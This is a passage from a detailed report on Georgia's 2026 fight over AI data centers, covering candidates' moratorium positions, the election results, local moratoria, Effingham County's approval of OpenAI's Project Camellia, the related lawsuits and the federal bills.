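The two ideas could be combined. A study might supply the definitions that Warnock's conditions lack, such as how to tell whether a data center has raised anyone's bill, and his conditions would give the study specific questions to answer. Bottoms does not appear to have proposed combining them. In the statements above, she also did not say how long her pause would last or whether she would impose it by executive order or leave it to the legislature.

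### Jackson's five tests

Rick Jackson, the Republican nominee and a billionaire healthcare executive, opposed a statewide pause. In remarks that the Atlanta paper published two days before Warnock's visit, he said each community should decide for itself whether to accept a data center. SaportaReport, an Atlanta news site, reported that he argued at the chamber's August luncheon that data centers could bring in enough money for some counties to eliminate property taxes. The site called him "the pro-data center candidate in this race".

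His written plan was more demanding than that label suggests. In an August opinion piece, he wrote that data centers must have local support, bring a clear local benefit, "pay their own way" and meet strong environmental standards. Bunch (2026), in *Where they stand*, listed five conditions that a project would have to meet before it could move forward under his proposal:

- local support
- an analysis of its financial benefits
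- full payment of the costs of its utility use
- a transparency agreement covering its operations
- strict environmental standards

As written, Jackson's proposal is closer to Warnock's plan than to Kemp's. Warnock and Jackson would each require every project to pass five tests, including ones on utility costs and pollution. If a state agency enforced Jackson's tests strictly, his "guardrails" might affect developers in much the same way as Warnock's moratorium.

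| | Warnock (28 August) | Bottoms (since April) | Jackson (August and September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statewide halt | Yes | Yes | No |
| When a project could go ahead | When it meets five conditions | When the state has studied the industry's effects | When it meets five conditions |
| Local power to refuse | Not among the conditions | Not specified | Yes |

The lists differ most on secrecy and taxes. Jackson's transparency agreement would govern how a data center operates, so it would not necessarily have stopped OpenAI and the development authority from negotiating under NDAs. He did not include a limit on tax breaks, but he required local support, which Warnock did not.

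It is not clear whose support Jackson meant. Bunch wrote that residents would have the final say, but according to the Atlanta paper's August article, local officials would. Residents and officials in Effingham would probably have given opposite answers.

### The candidates' own ties to the industry

Jackson was an investor in a large data center project in rural northeast Texas. His state financial disclosure listed him as head of Datahub Developers LLC, and a local group had organized against projects linked to the company, according to *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with the industry* (Bluestein, 2026). Jackson said the investment gave him firsthand knowledge of the business.

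On 14 September Bottoms called on him to pledge to divest from every data center project he was involved in. His campaign called her a "two-faced, double-talking politician" and demanded the client list from her time as a consultant. She offered to release it once he disclosed his own records.

In 2018, as mayor, Bottoms led the city's economic development authority when it approved a tax break worth at least $1 million for Coda, a Georgia Tech office project that includes a computing center. Her campaign argued that Coda was very different from the data center campuses developers now propose. That is a fair distinction, because Coda's computers are inside an office building.

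Jackson's stake is the more serious of the two because it was current, but it is weak evidence that he opposed a pause for personal gain. A moratorium in Georgia would not have stopped a project in Texas and might have sent it business.

The Georgia Chamber endorsed Jackson in September, and on the day of the clash it launched a six-figure advertising campaign in favor of data centers. By 19 October, candidates of both parties faced scrutiny over their interests in the industry, according to *Growth of data centers becomes a defining issue of the midterms* (Rocha, 2026).

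### Ossoff and Collins

Ossoff concentrated on household bills. In April he told the chair of FERC, the federal energy regulator, in a letter that his office would investigate how data centers affected utility bills in Georgia, according to a news article that the blog willybegoode (2026) reposted. On the day of Warnock's visit, Ossoff's office told The Current that federal officials had not answered his appeals or Warnock's. Ossoff does not appear to have taken a public position on a statewide moratorium.

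His Republican opponent, Representative Mike Collins, told reporters at the August chamber luncheon that data centers "are local issues" and that communities should decide about them. He added that the United States was in an AI race with China, as Buis reported. Kemp made the same two arguments. Collins spoke about three weeks before Warnock's visit, so he was not replying to Warnock, and no later reply from Collins has turned up.

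Neither Warnock nor Ossoff had an obvious reason to say more about the moratorium. U.S. senators cannot vote on a Georgia moratorium, and Ossoff would have had to defend the idea in a race that could decide control of the Senate. Warnock was not up for reelection for another two years.

### Who took up Warnock's proposal

No candidate for governor, the Senate or the PSC appears to have endorsed or rejected Warnock's five conditions by name.

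Bottoms came closest to supporting Warnock. At events on 13 and 14 September she repeated her call for a temporary halt, saying that Georgia should not "take another step forward" until it understood the effects on consumers. She also told the Atlanta paper's podcast that various leaders elsewhere had made similar proposals. She did not name Warnock in that remark and was defending the plan she had held since April. Jackson was answering Bottoms when he opposed a statewide pause, but his position would also rule out Warnock's version.

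None of them seems to have changed position because of Warnock. Bottoms already had the more familiar proposal, and she may have seen little to gain from adding five conditions that opponents could criticize. His call helped Democrats more generally. Bluestein wrote that the party saw an opportunity on data centers, and he linked to coverage of Warnock's visit as an example of the backlash across the state.

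### The Public Service Commission races

The PSC races were for the only statewide offices on the ballot with direct power over what data centers pay for electricity. Peter Hubbard, the Democratic incumbent who had criticized OpenAI's contract, faced Fitz Johnson, the Republican he had unseated a year earlier. Democrat Shelia Edwards ran against Republican Josh Tolbert for the seat of Tricia Pridemore, who had chosen to run for Congress instead. Pridemore lost that race and now works for a company that builds data centers, according to *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026).

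In an article published on 1 September, Tolbert told Buis that Senate bills and companies' pledges to protect ratepayers "don't comprehensively solve the problem", and that the PSC had to do the work. Much like Senator Hufstetler, he argued for tougher regulation without a moratorium.

Industry groups nevertheless spent more than $3 million supporting him in an effort to keep the commission Republican, Swartz (2026) reported in *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*. Climate groups raised more than $2 million for Hubbard, Edwards and other Democrats. Swartz called the total unprecedented for these races.

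### What the polls measured

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution polled Georgians on data centers twice in 2026. In April, majorities of likely primary voters in both parties opposed a data center in their own community. The University of Georgia conducted the second poll by telephone from 7 to 15 October, with 1,000 likely general election voters and a margin of error of 3.1 points. *AJC poll* (Donastorg, 2026) reported that 61% opposed building more data centers in Georgia to serve AI, including 47% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats.

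Republican opposition had been nearly 53% in April, but the lower figure in October does not show that Republicans had become less opposed to data centers. The April question was about the voter's own community, while the October question was about the whole state. Primary voters also differ from people who vote only in November, and the margin of error is larger for one party's voters than for the full sample.

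Opposition was also common outside Georgia. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) described national opinion in August as having swung from cautiously optimistic to largely negative.

None of these questions was about a moratorium. Someone who opposes more data centers would probably accept a halt, but a supporter would not necessarily reject one. Michael Fleming, a lifelong Democrat in Douglasville, told Donastorg that he was "for the data centers" provided they came with regulation. He would presumably count as a supporter in the poll, yet Warnock's conditions might suit him.

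The October poll also suggests that many opponents of data centers were not basing their vote on the issue. It showed Bottoms and Jackson deadlocked, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Latest Georgia Polls on Elections and Key State Issues*. In a tie, Bottoms could have had at most 50% of the sample, but 61% opposed more data centers, so at least 11% opposed them without backing the candidate who wanted to pause construction. Some may have been satisfied with Jackson's guardrails, and others cared more about something else.

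### The results of 3 November

Bottoms beat Jackson, who conceded that night (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Keisha Lance Bottoms wins Georgia governor race in historic election*, 2026). She had 55% of the vote in a partial count (Duckett, *Election Results*, 2026). She will be the first Black woman to govern a U.S. state and is the first Democrat to win Georgia's governorship in more than 20 years (Rocha, *Keisha Lance Bottoms will be Georgia’s next governor in historic win*, 2026).

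Ossoff had led Collins in the October poll. On election night, Democrats swept Georgia's statewide offices as part of a national wave that also brought them to power in Congress. Hubbard won a six-year term on the PSC and Edwards defeated Tolbert. With Alicia Johnson, they will give Democrats three of the five seats and their first majority there in more than two decades. Democrats also took the state House, WSB-TV reported, but Republicans kept the state Senate.

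### How much data centers had to do with it

Some activists saw the PSC results as voters' judgment of the data center industry. Codi Norred of Georgia Interfaith Power & Light told Swartz that the results showed "how much people care about data centers and rising power bills".

Those two causes are hard to separate. Democrats had already won two PSC seats in November 2025, before OpenAI announced anything in Effingham. The commission had by then approved six rate increases in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bill. Georgia Power then froze its basic rates and lowered bills in the summer of 2026, but Republicans still lost. Either voters expected data centers to push bills up again, or they were still angry about the earlier increases, or the national wave carried Democratic PSC candidates along with the rest of the party.

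Brionté McCorkle, who directs Georgia Conservation Voters, thought hostility to data centers was largely a proxy for worries about the cost of living. Voters see "all these billionaires and trillionaires making all this money" while they struggle to pay their bills, she said in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (Hansen, 2026). Stewart Bragg, a political consultant, had similarly told Buis before the vote that data centers might not sway people, but power bills, water use and quality of life could.

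Capital B, a news organization that covers Black communities, pointed out that lower-income Black households in Georgia typically spend a larger share of their income on energy than white ones, partly because their homes are less efficient. A rise in rates would therefore hurt these Black households more.

Major factors unrelated to the industry also contributed to the result, and Bottoms might well have won without mentioning data centers. Bluestein (2026) reported in *Angry voters put Georgia’s GOP grip to the test, AJC poll says* that in October nearly six in ten likely voters said the country was on the wrong track, and a majority disapproved of President Donald Trump's performance.

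Georgia's ballots included no statewide or local referendum on data centers. The closest thing to a vote on Project Camellia was the Effingham commission race in which Burdette was defending his seat. No exit poll or county-by-county analysis appears to have isolated the data center issue. A useful analysis would test whether Democrats gained more in counties with a disputed project than in similar counties without one, and whether the PSC candidates outperformed the rest of the ticket.

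The result shows at least that supporting a pause did not prevent Bottoms from winning, despite Kemp's warnings and the chamber's opposition. That should make other Georgia politicians less afraid of the idea. Her win does not show that voters wanted Warnock's version, which no winning candidate had campaigned on.

### What the winners said about 2027

Edwards made the clearest commitment, calling on 4 November for a moratorium of more than a year, though she will not be able to impose one. She also said data centers needed a "guardrail" to operate within.

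The new PSC majority can do more about the price of electricity, though not immediately. 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026) reports that one commissioner admitted it would be difficult to reverse past decisions, especially those on Plant Vogtle. OpenAI's power contract is also a past decision. The commission's best opportunity will probably be Georgia Power's 2028 rate case, when it can hold the utility to its promises about household bills.

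Bottoms was more cautious after winning than before. On 6 December she told legislators at a conference in Athens that she would sign an executive order pausing tax incentives for data centers and would ask lawmakers to repeal the sales-tax exemption. She did not mention a pause in construction, and her office did not immediately clarify whether she still planned one, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Bottoms Pledges Data Center Crackdown as First Major Test* (2026), an unsigned article on a small news site. The construction pause had been her main promise on data centers, but leaving it out of one speech does not mean she has dropped it.

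The order may have little effect by itself. The exemption is part of state law, and some legal analysts doubt that a governor can suspend it or override existing agreements without the legislature.

Repeal looks more achievable than a moratorium. A Republican Senate voted in 2024 to suspend the same exemption, but Kemp vetoed the bill. He leaves office in January, and Republican senators such as Brass and Hufstetler still attack the industry's subsidies. A moratorium would have an easier start in a Democratic House than Romman's and Derrick Jackson's bills had in 2026, but it would need Republican votes in the Senate, where no comparable support for a halt has emerged.

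Repealing the exemption would partly meet Warnock's condition on tax giveaways, but it would not affect property tax deals that counties make themselves, such as the 50% abatement Effingham's development authority gave OpenAI.

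## What local governments decided, August to December 2026

Warnock could only call for a moratorium, but Georgia's cities and counties could impose one within their own borders, and many already had. The City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) was on the city council's agenda for 27 August, the day before Warnock visited Effingham. The council unanimously passed the 155-day moratorium. The Current GA (2026) reported that about 40 other local governments in Georgia had moratoria by then. Warnock had counted 24 in his letter to the EPA five weeks earlier. The counts may use different methods, but local moratoria were clearly spreading before he called for a statewide one.

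OpenAI was a large part of the reason local governments on the coast acted. AJC (2026) reported that they became more active in the weeks after the company's July announcement, and more so after 12 August, when a feasibility study for a data center in Jesup, about 90 minutes from Savannah, became public. A few places had acted earlier. Camden County adopted the coast's first county moratorium in April, and the city of Kingsland followed after receiving the area's first full application for a data center. Garden City, next to Savannah, began a six-month halt in June, according to The Current GA (2026).

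Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, said the city would "not be immune from that pressure". It is unclear how much pressure there was. The city's press office said Savannah had already been approached about a larger data center, but Trip Tollison of the Savannah Economic Development Authority told the Atlanta paper that no large developer had shown interest. Smaller operators had looked at reusing empty buildings, and the city has a paper mill that closed in 2025 and several million square feet of vacant warehouses.

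Officials in Richmond Hill, another coastal city, said their development ordinance already prohibited data centers, Jones reported on the day of Warnock's visit.

### Decisions before and after Warnock's call

Two large counties near Atlanta had extended existing data center moratoriums earlier in August: Cobb County (WSB-TV, *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days*, 2026) and Cherokee County, which had no ordinance written for data centers (WSB-TV, *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote*, 2026).

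Other counties acted after Warnock spoke. Chatham County, which surrounds Savannah, moved to match the city's 155-day freeze, according to Direct Message News' *Chatham County, Georgia just moved to freeze new large-scale data centers* (2026). Liberty County stopped accepting applications although no data center was under way there, its attorney, Kelly Davis, told the Coastal Courier (*County approves 120-day moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Baxtel reported that commissioners in Dade County, in northwestern Georgia, voted unanimously after an Atlanta company explored a 300-megawatt project.

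| Local government | Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb County | By 12 August | Extended its moratorium by 180 days |
| Cherokee County | By 20 August | More than doubled the length of its moratorium |
| Savannah | 27 August | Adopted a 155-day moratorium |
| Bulloch County | 1 September | Rejected a lasting ban but kept its moratorium |
| Dougherty County | By 2 September | Extended its moratorium by 180 days |
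| Chatham County | By 14 September | Moved to adopt a 155-day moratorium |
| Liberty County | October | Adopted a 120-day moratorium |
| Dade County | 5 November | Adopted a 90-day moratorium |
| Effingham County | 17 November | Postponed a decision on a moratorium until January |
| Bulloch County | 1 December | Extended its moratorium by six months |

None of these governments appears to have cited Warnock, and Savannah, Cobb and Cherokee voted before he spoke. Dade was concerned about a specific project, and Chatham was following Savannah. His call may have made a halt look more respectable to some commissioners, but the votes after 28 August seem to continue what local governments were already doing.

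In Bulloch County, which borders Effingham, support for a pause did not extend to a ban. On 1 September, commissioners voted 4 to 3 against a zoning amendment that would have permanently barred data centers, with the chairman breaking a tie, according to the Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026). At the meeting, Commissioner Nick Newkirk put a loudspeaker on the dais and measured 60 decibels at the back of the room, similar to the level he had recorded near the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. Three months later, the three commissioners present all voted to extend the temporary halt, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026).

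### How a local moratorium works

Savannah's ordinance is a good example because the city published a detailed draft. During the moratorium, city staff may not accept, process or approve applications for large data centers, whether for rezoning, building permits or site plans. The city holds applications that are already pending and preserves their filing dates. Meanwhile, officials must study whether the water, sewer, power and road systems could support such projects, how the projects would affect jobs, tax revenue and property values, and what limits the city should set on noise, lighting and water use.

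The draft would block new data centers of 10 megawatts or more, as well as the conversion of any warehouse or industrial building of at least 200,000 square feet into a data center of any capacity. To prevent a developer from dividing one large project into several small ones, the City of Savannah would count data centers together if they share an owner or infrastructure, or stand within 1,000 feet of one another.

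The moratorium expires automatically in late January 2027. The council may extend it once, by up to 60 days, and only if the study is unfinished. Dougherty County officials, by contrast, confirmed that they could renew their moratorium any number of times, according to Direct Message News' *Dougherty County, Georgia just extended its data center moratorium another 180 days* (2026).

Savannah's lawyers evidently thought a short moratorium would be easier to defend in court. The draft stresses that the moratorium is temporary and leaves owners other profitable uses for their land. This language is meant to defeat any claim that the city has effectively taken their property without compensation. The moratorium Warnock called for has no end date, so a developer might have a better argument against it, though courts could judge a state law differently from a city ordinance.

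Like Warnock's proposal, the draft allows exceptions for individual projects, but on much stricter terms. A developer must make binding commitments, backed by financial guarantees, to offset the project's effects on water, power and roads, and must comply with the city's noise and environmental rules. These conditions resemble Warnock's, but the developer must also prove that refusing the exception would destroy all economically viable use of the land. Few warehouse owners could prove that, however well they designed their data center, so the exception protects the city from lawsuits more than it rewards good projects.

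### What a local moratorium cannot reach

A local moratorium applies only within the boundaries of the government that passes it, so Savannah's could not affect Project Camellia, about 30 minutes' drive from downtown. County moratoria also exclude the cities inside the county. Bulloch's covers only land outside city limits, so Statesboro, the largest city in the county, wrote its own rules. Its council voted 3 to 1 to limit data centers' size, location, noise and use of utilities instead of banning them, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Statesboro Council Approves Data Center Ordinance in 3-1 Vote*. Chatham's moratorium has the same gap unless Savannah, Pooler and Garden City keep similar rules.

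Projects that are far enough along are usually exempt too. Savannah's draft exempts a developer who already has a valid building permit and has spent a substantial amount of money in reliance on it.

Cities and counties also can't do much about electricity bills. Savannah's draft expressly excludes power companies and the PSC, because Georgia courts have struck down local rules that intrude on the state's authority over utilities. A local government can therefore act on Warnock's condition about noise and light, and partly on those about water and local tax breaks. It can't fully meet his first condition or repeal the state's sales-tax exemption.

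These limits support his argument for statewide rules. On the coast, so many neighboring governments paused at about the same time that a developer could not easily move next door, but the pauses end on different dates, several of them early in 2027.

A pause is also a poor guide to what a community will eventually decide. Brian Connolly, who teaches land use law at the University of Michigan, told GPB in 2025 that governments usually adopt moratoria because they are not ready for a data center, and that ordinances tend to follow. Those ordinances vary widely. Rules in Lumpkin and Forsyth counties may effectively keep data centers out, according to Manganiello of Chattahoochee Riverkeeper. Bartow County welcomes them, but requires a 200-foot buffer and keeps noise below 65 decibels by day and 55 at night. The 60-decibel sound that Newkirk played in Bulloch would be allowed in Bartow only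 during the day.

Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a coastal advocacy group, supported Savannah's halt but told the Atlanta paper that governments must use the time to write strong laws. These governments should be judged by whether they do, but in December it was still too early to judge most of them.

### Effingham's site plan

Effingham's commissioners had to decide on Project Camellia itself. By the end of August, the Coastal Regional Commission had finished its report on the project's effects on traffic, the environment and public services. Callanan said the report was the last thing the county needed before it could approve the preliminary site plan, according to the Effingham Herald.

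The commissioners were in a weak position to refuse because the county's zoning allowed a data center on the land, and rejecting a plan that met the county's standards would probably have brought a lawsuit from OpenAI. They bargained over the design instead. Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* that officials had pressed the company to exceed those standards to show that it would be a good neighbor.

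The county set the vote for 3 November, Election Day. Roger Burdette, whose district includes the site, was on the ballot. He told The Current GA (2026) in July that he had been skeptical of data centers until the spring tour of OpenAI's Texas campus.

On the evening of the vote, Burdette questioned Rich Modliszewski, who represented OpenAI's affiliate Octans, at length. He wanted assurances that the company would build a 20-foot earth berm to reduce noise, and said he needed clearer answers on safety. Modliszewski replied that the plan was preliminary and that engineers would settle many details later, in the development plan, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026). Planners often work in this order, but it meant commissioners would have to approve the layout before they knew how well it would protect the neighbors. Burdette moved to postpone the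 vote until 17 November, and all his colleagues agreed.

He had been asking for firmer commitments since August, and he made his motion on the evening of Election Day, too late to sway many voters, so it was probably not an appeal to them.

OpenAI returned two weeks later with a plan that included a longer berm and a belt of vegetation to dampen sound. The campus would now have six buildings instead of four, with no added floor space. Burdette said the new plan put him "much more at ease", and the commissioners approved it unanimously.

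The delay produced modest changes, but Van Brimmer's account of them does not include a noise limit for the campus. A berm is meant to reduce noise, but a limit like Bartow's would give residents a number to enforce if the berm did not work.

Opponents filled the chamber, held up signs and called out "shame". Barbara Crowder, 89, told commissioners that approving the project was "a sin, a big sin". Burdette answered, "It's not just you," and said, without giving numbers, that he often hears from constituents who support OpenAI because of the free school meals and the prospect of lower property taxes.

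The county must still review a detailed development plan, the last of its three reviews, before OpenAI can break ground. The company also needs the federal permit to fill wetlands. Workers were already preparing the site in November, and OpenAI still planned to start construction in early 2027.

### The county's own moratorium

Effingham's commissioners had been considering a moratorium on future data centers since early August, about three weeks before Warnock's visit, the Effingham Herald's *Project Camellia* reported. Residents asked again for a moratorium on 29 August and in October, when many also wanted to require conditional-use approval for data centers, according to the Herald's *Effingham County Faces Calls for Stricter Data Center Rules* (2026).

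Effingham County commissioners approved OpenAI's plan on 17 November and, the same night, put off the moratorium until January 2027. They wanted to hear from the county's cities and give their lawyers time to refine the wording. They also said they were unaware of any additional data centers, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026).

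If that is so, waiting until January probably does the county little harm. But residents had heard similar assurances in the spring, while the development authority was negotiating with OpenAI. The stated reasons for waiting are also not very persuasive. A county halt would not apply inside cities such as Rincon, which already has its own rule confining data centers to industrial land or large sites. Coordinating with those cities makes sense, but the county could have paused applications on the land it controls without waiting for them. Savannah's council passed a long and careful ordinance about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

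It is uncertain whether the commissioners all agreed to postpone. Focal News' *Effingham County Commission Approves Preliminary Site Plan* (2026) reported a 4 to 1 vote to postpone and described Commissioner Beth Helmly as worried about the message it would send. But the article conflicts with Van Brimmer's on a basic detail, Crowder's age, and other reports do not give a vote count.

The commissioners also discussed making data centers a conditional use, which would require developers to present their plans at a public meeting and win approval, even on industrial land. This would do more than Warnock's five conditions to address his complaint that nobody had held a hearing. Unlike a moratorium, it would also have no expiry date. Under the commission's rules, members introduce such a change at one meeting and vote at another, so they could vote no earlier than 3 December. No report of the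 outcome has been found.

Neither measure would apply to Project Camellia, the data center that caused the dispute, so Effingham may end up with much stricter rules for the next one.

### The county's election results

At the July open house, a construction worker had told Burdette to expect voters to remove him in November, The Current GA reported. Burdette's opponent in District 2, Ainsworth, campaigned for change while Burdette defended his record, according to the Effingham Herald. The District 3 candidates, DeLoach and Hoffman, also disagreed about the data center.

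Opponents of the project organized a write-in campaign for a candidate who received almost 1,000 votes. Van Brimmer counted the campaign among several efforts against OpenAI and the county that had mostly failed, but did not name the candidate or the seat, so it is not certain that this was Ainsworth's race or that Burdette won. Almost 1,000 write-in votes is still a lot for one district in a county of 75,000 people, because writing in a name takes more effort than marking one.

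Voters also rejected a SPLOST, a special sales tax that Georgia counties use for projects such as roads and public buildings, which left $200 million of projects unfunded. They approved property tax relief, according to headlines alongside the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026).

Voters may have rejected the sales tax to punish county leaders, who had kept OpenAI's plans secret and were now asking for money. Or they may have thought OpenAI's payments made the tax unnecessary, or simply disliked paying it. On both questions, the side that promised lower taxes won. The approval of property tax relief helps the county's plan to abolish its tax on owner-occupied homes, but a person could vote for that relief without wanting the data center that is supposed to pay for it.

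The sales-tax defeat makes the county more dependent on OpenAI. With $200 million less for building projects, commissioners will find it harder to cut taxes, and they have more to lose if the campus is late or smaller than planned.

The Herald reported that Effingham's Democrats saw signs of political change in the results. Their party had just done well across Georgia, so any local gains may not have been due to the data center.

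### The three lawsuits

Opponents had filed three lawsuits by mid-November. They have different targets, and only some of what the plaintiffs want could stop the project.

On 4 August, Effingham County commissioners gave final approval to Ordinance 2026-352, which allows data centers on industrial land. Michelle Finch-Mincey, Lehman Mincey Jr. and Raymond Carver sued the county over the ordinance in Effingham County Superior Court on 2 September. The plaintiffs say the county's code required two public hearings, one before the planning board and one before the commission, and that neither took place. They also cite a state law that requires a hearing before certain zoning decisions, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026).

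They also say that Callanan, the county manager, signed an NDA with OpenAI, that commissioners weakened the planning board's role without following the rules, that officials gave a private company information about residents, and that the county did not properly announce a closed session. They allege possible conflicts of interest as well. No court has yet tested these claims, and a county spokesperson declined to comment on the case.

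Commissioners passed the ordinance less than two weeks after hundreds of residents had complained that nobody had consulted them. If the county did skip the hearings, it did so despite those complaints. Greg Gilluly, a former federal prosecutor and one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told The Current GA that the suit attacked the process, "not necessarily" AI.

A win for the plaintiffs might not affect Camellia, which they did not ask the court to stop. The county had also listed data centers as a permitted use in industrial zones in early 2025, more than a year before the August ordinance they are challenging. If that earlier listing is valid on its own, a ruling against the ordinance could change very little. But if the judge finds that the county never properly allowed data centers without special approval, OpenAI's site plan would be at much greater risk.

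The second case, from September, involves One Hundred Miles and the development authority's land deal with OpenAI. The Herald reported that by early November the plaintiffs had asked a Superior Court judge to void the deal. Land records show that OpenAI paid $773.6 million, more than twice the roughly $350 million the authority received.

Of the three, this is the most direct threat to the project, because OpenAI cannot build on land it does not own. But the buyer has already paid, the authority has promised some of its share to the county and schools, and commissioners have cut taxes in anticipation of that money. A judge who found that the authority had broken the rules might therefore look for a remedy that did not require undoing the sale.

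The three residents filed their racketeering suit against OpenAI and county officials on 6 November in Effingham County State Court, a local trial court. They allege a conspiracy and seek compensatory, punitive and triple damages.

Racketeering is difficult to prove. Plaintiffs generally have to show a pattern of related crimes, so evidence that officials negotiated in secret or treated residents badly would not be enough. They also have to prove that the pattern caused them a loss, which may be hard before OpenAI has built anything. Baxtel describes only demands for money, so the suit does not appear to ask the court to stop construction. It could still be expensive for the defendants and might force them to hand over records.

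No ruling has been found in any of the three cases. OpenAI can keep building in the meantime, and the more it builds, the harder it will be for a court to order a complete reversal.

### The civil rights complaint

On 27 July, five days after OpenAI's announcement, a resident of Guyton emailed the EPA a *Complaint Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2026), which accuses the county commissioners of discrimination. It also lists the school district, the state's Department of Community Affairs and the Coastal Regional Commission as recipients of federal funds. The EPA removed the resident's name before publishing the complaint.

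The complainant argues that the county put the campus beside working-class families who had moved there because they could not afford homes in Savannah. The site is less than a quarter of a mile from houses and less than half a mile from Blandford Elementary School, where 51% of pupils come from low-income households. The complainant also fears that constant low-frequency noise would harm children's sleep and learning, and that diesel generators would pollute the playground. According to the complaint, the county has more than 8,500 acres of more isolated industrial land, including some near Plant McIntosh.

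Title VI bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. It does not cover income, and the complainant offers no evidence about the race or national origin of the people near the site. The legal claim will probably fail for that reason, even if the criticism of the location has merit.

The resident also accuses the county of spending five years widening roads and laying sewers for a technology campus while telling people the work was for new housing. OpenAI did not meet the development authority until October 2025, so the county can't have begun that work for OpenAI. It may have had other industry in mind for the park.

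The complainant asked the EPA to investigate, to make the county consider other sites, and to work with the state on a moratorium for Project Camellia until a full federal environmental study was complete. This moratorium request came a month before Warnock's and covered only one project. No EPA decision on the complaint has turned up.

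## What Warnock did next, and the bills in Congress

In the first days of September, the Office of Senator Raphael Warnock repeated the call in a news release, *Warnock Calls for Data Center Moratorium After Visiting OpenAI Site*, which restated the five conditions and quoted coverage from 13 news outlets around Georgia. The release announced no bill, hearing or new letter. On 5 September, WRGA, a radio station in Rome, across the state from Effingham, ran most of the text unchanged as *Warnock Calls for Data Center Moratorium After Visiting Open AI Sit* (2026). Warnock had also promoted the idea in an Instagram video.

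The Effingham Herald, in one of the quoted reports, described a slightly different proposal. It wrote that Warnock wanted a halt until residents had a meaningful voice in whether such projects get built, a condition that is not on his own list.

News searches on 6 December 2026 found no moratorium bill by Warnock and no comment from him on the county's November approval of OpenAI's site plan. The searches could have missed a bill that reporters ignored, but Warnock had just drawn so much coverage that a moratorium bill from him would probably have made the news.

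It is also unclear whether the EPA answered his July letter. The agency had not done so by 28 August, and the September release mentioned the letter but no reply.

His clearest actions on data centers that autumn were votes on two federal bills.

### What a senator can do about a state matter

Congress can regulate data center companies directly, but under long-standing Supreme Court rulings it cannot order Georgia to pass a moratorium or make county officials enforce one, so a federal version of Warnock's plan would have to apply to the developers.

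Some of his conditions would fit into federal law more easily than others. According to Duyshart and Nober's *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation* (National Association of Counties), federal and state governments regulate electricity markets, while counties help decide where data centers and power lines go. Congress also has broad power over air and water pollution, but a much smaller role in county noise rules and property tax abatements.

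Congress can get around some of these limits by attaching conditions to federal grants, provided that the conditions are clear, related to the purpose of the grant and not so harsh that states have no real choice. It could, for instance, deny certain water grants to counties whose officials sign NDAs with developers. Warnock had already secured $50 million for communities where growth strains water and power supplies, so such a condition would have been a natural next step. But a county that expected $870 million from OpenAI might have gone without the grant.

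A senator can also write to federal agencies with questions, but the agencies may ignore the letter. Committees have more leverage because they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which Democrats will find easier to arrange when they take power in Congress in January.

The wetlands permit for Project Camellia gave Warnock a more direct way to intervene. While the Army Corps of Engineers was taking comments, he could have asked it for a public hearing or a closer review. It is not clear whether he did.

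Warnock's remaining option is public pressure, which he used in August. A senator can apply it easily, but it works only if someone with the power to act yields to it.

### The federal bills

Six measures in Congress overlapped with Warnock's conditions. The largest was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which mainly speeds up federal permits for energy projects.

| Measure | Conditions it would help meet | Status by 6 December 2026 | Warnock's position |
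|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Electric bills, weakly | Passed the House; stalled in the Senate | Voted to take it up |
| GRID Savings Act | Electric bills | Introduced 3 August; no vote found | None found |
| BAAJA | Electric bills | Became law on 3 December | Voted against final passage |
| Data Center Community Empowerment Act | None directly | Sent to committee in the Senate; no vote found | None found |
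| Data Center Transparency Act | None directly, but would supply data on bills and pollution | Sent to committee in the Senate; no vote found | None found |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium | Electric bills and pollution, before the halt could end | Announced in March; no vote found | None found |

Judging by their published descriptions, none of the bills in Congress would ban NDAs, limit local tax breaks or set noise and light standards. Georgia would have to enact those parts of Warnock's list itself.

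### Who pays for the grid

The Ratepayer Protection Act was based on the idea that data centers should pay the full cost of the power plants and transmission upgrades they need, which hardly anyone in Congress disputed. A House committee approved it 52 to 0, according to E&E News' *House committee approves data center energy bill*, and the full House passed it 417 to 3 in September. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race for reelection, had announced a Senate version in July in *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026).

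The bill would require state regulators to consider a rule making data centers pay, but they could reject it. They would have to start within one year and finish within two. The rule would cover data centers that draw more than 100 megawatts, according to *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans from data center* (Boudreaux, 2026).

On 17 September, Husted tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it because he thought the bill did not go far enough, CBS News reported in *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. He proposed a stricter alternative, which also met opposition, according to KFYI's *Democrat Blocks Bill On Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026).

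Republicans tried again on 30 September, but the vote to take up the bill was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 needed. Warnock and Ossoff were two of only four Democrats who voted yes, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Their party's leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless". Democrats also knew that passing it could help Husted in November, according to the Associated Press's *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

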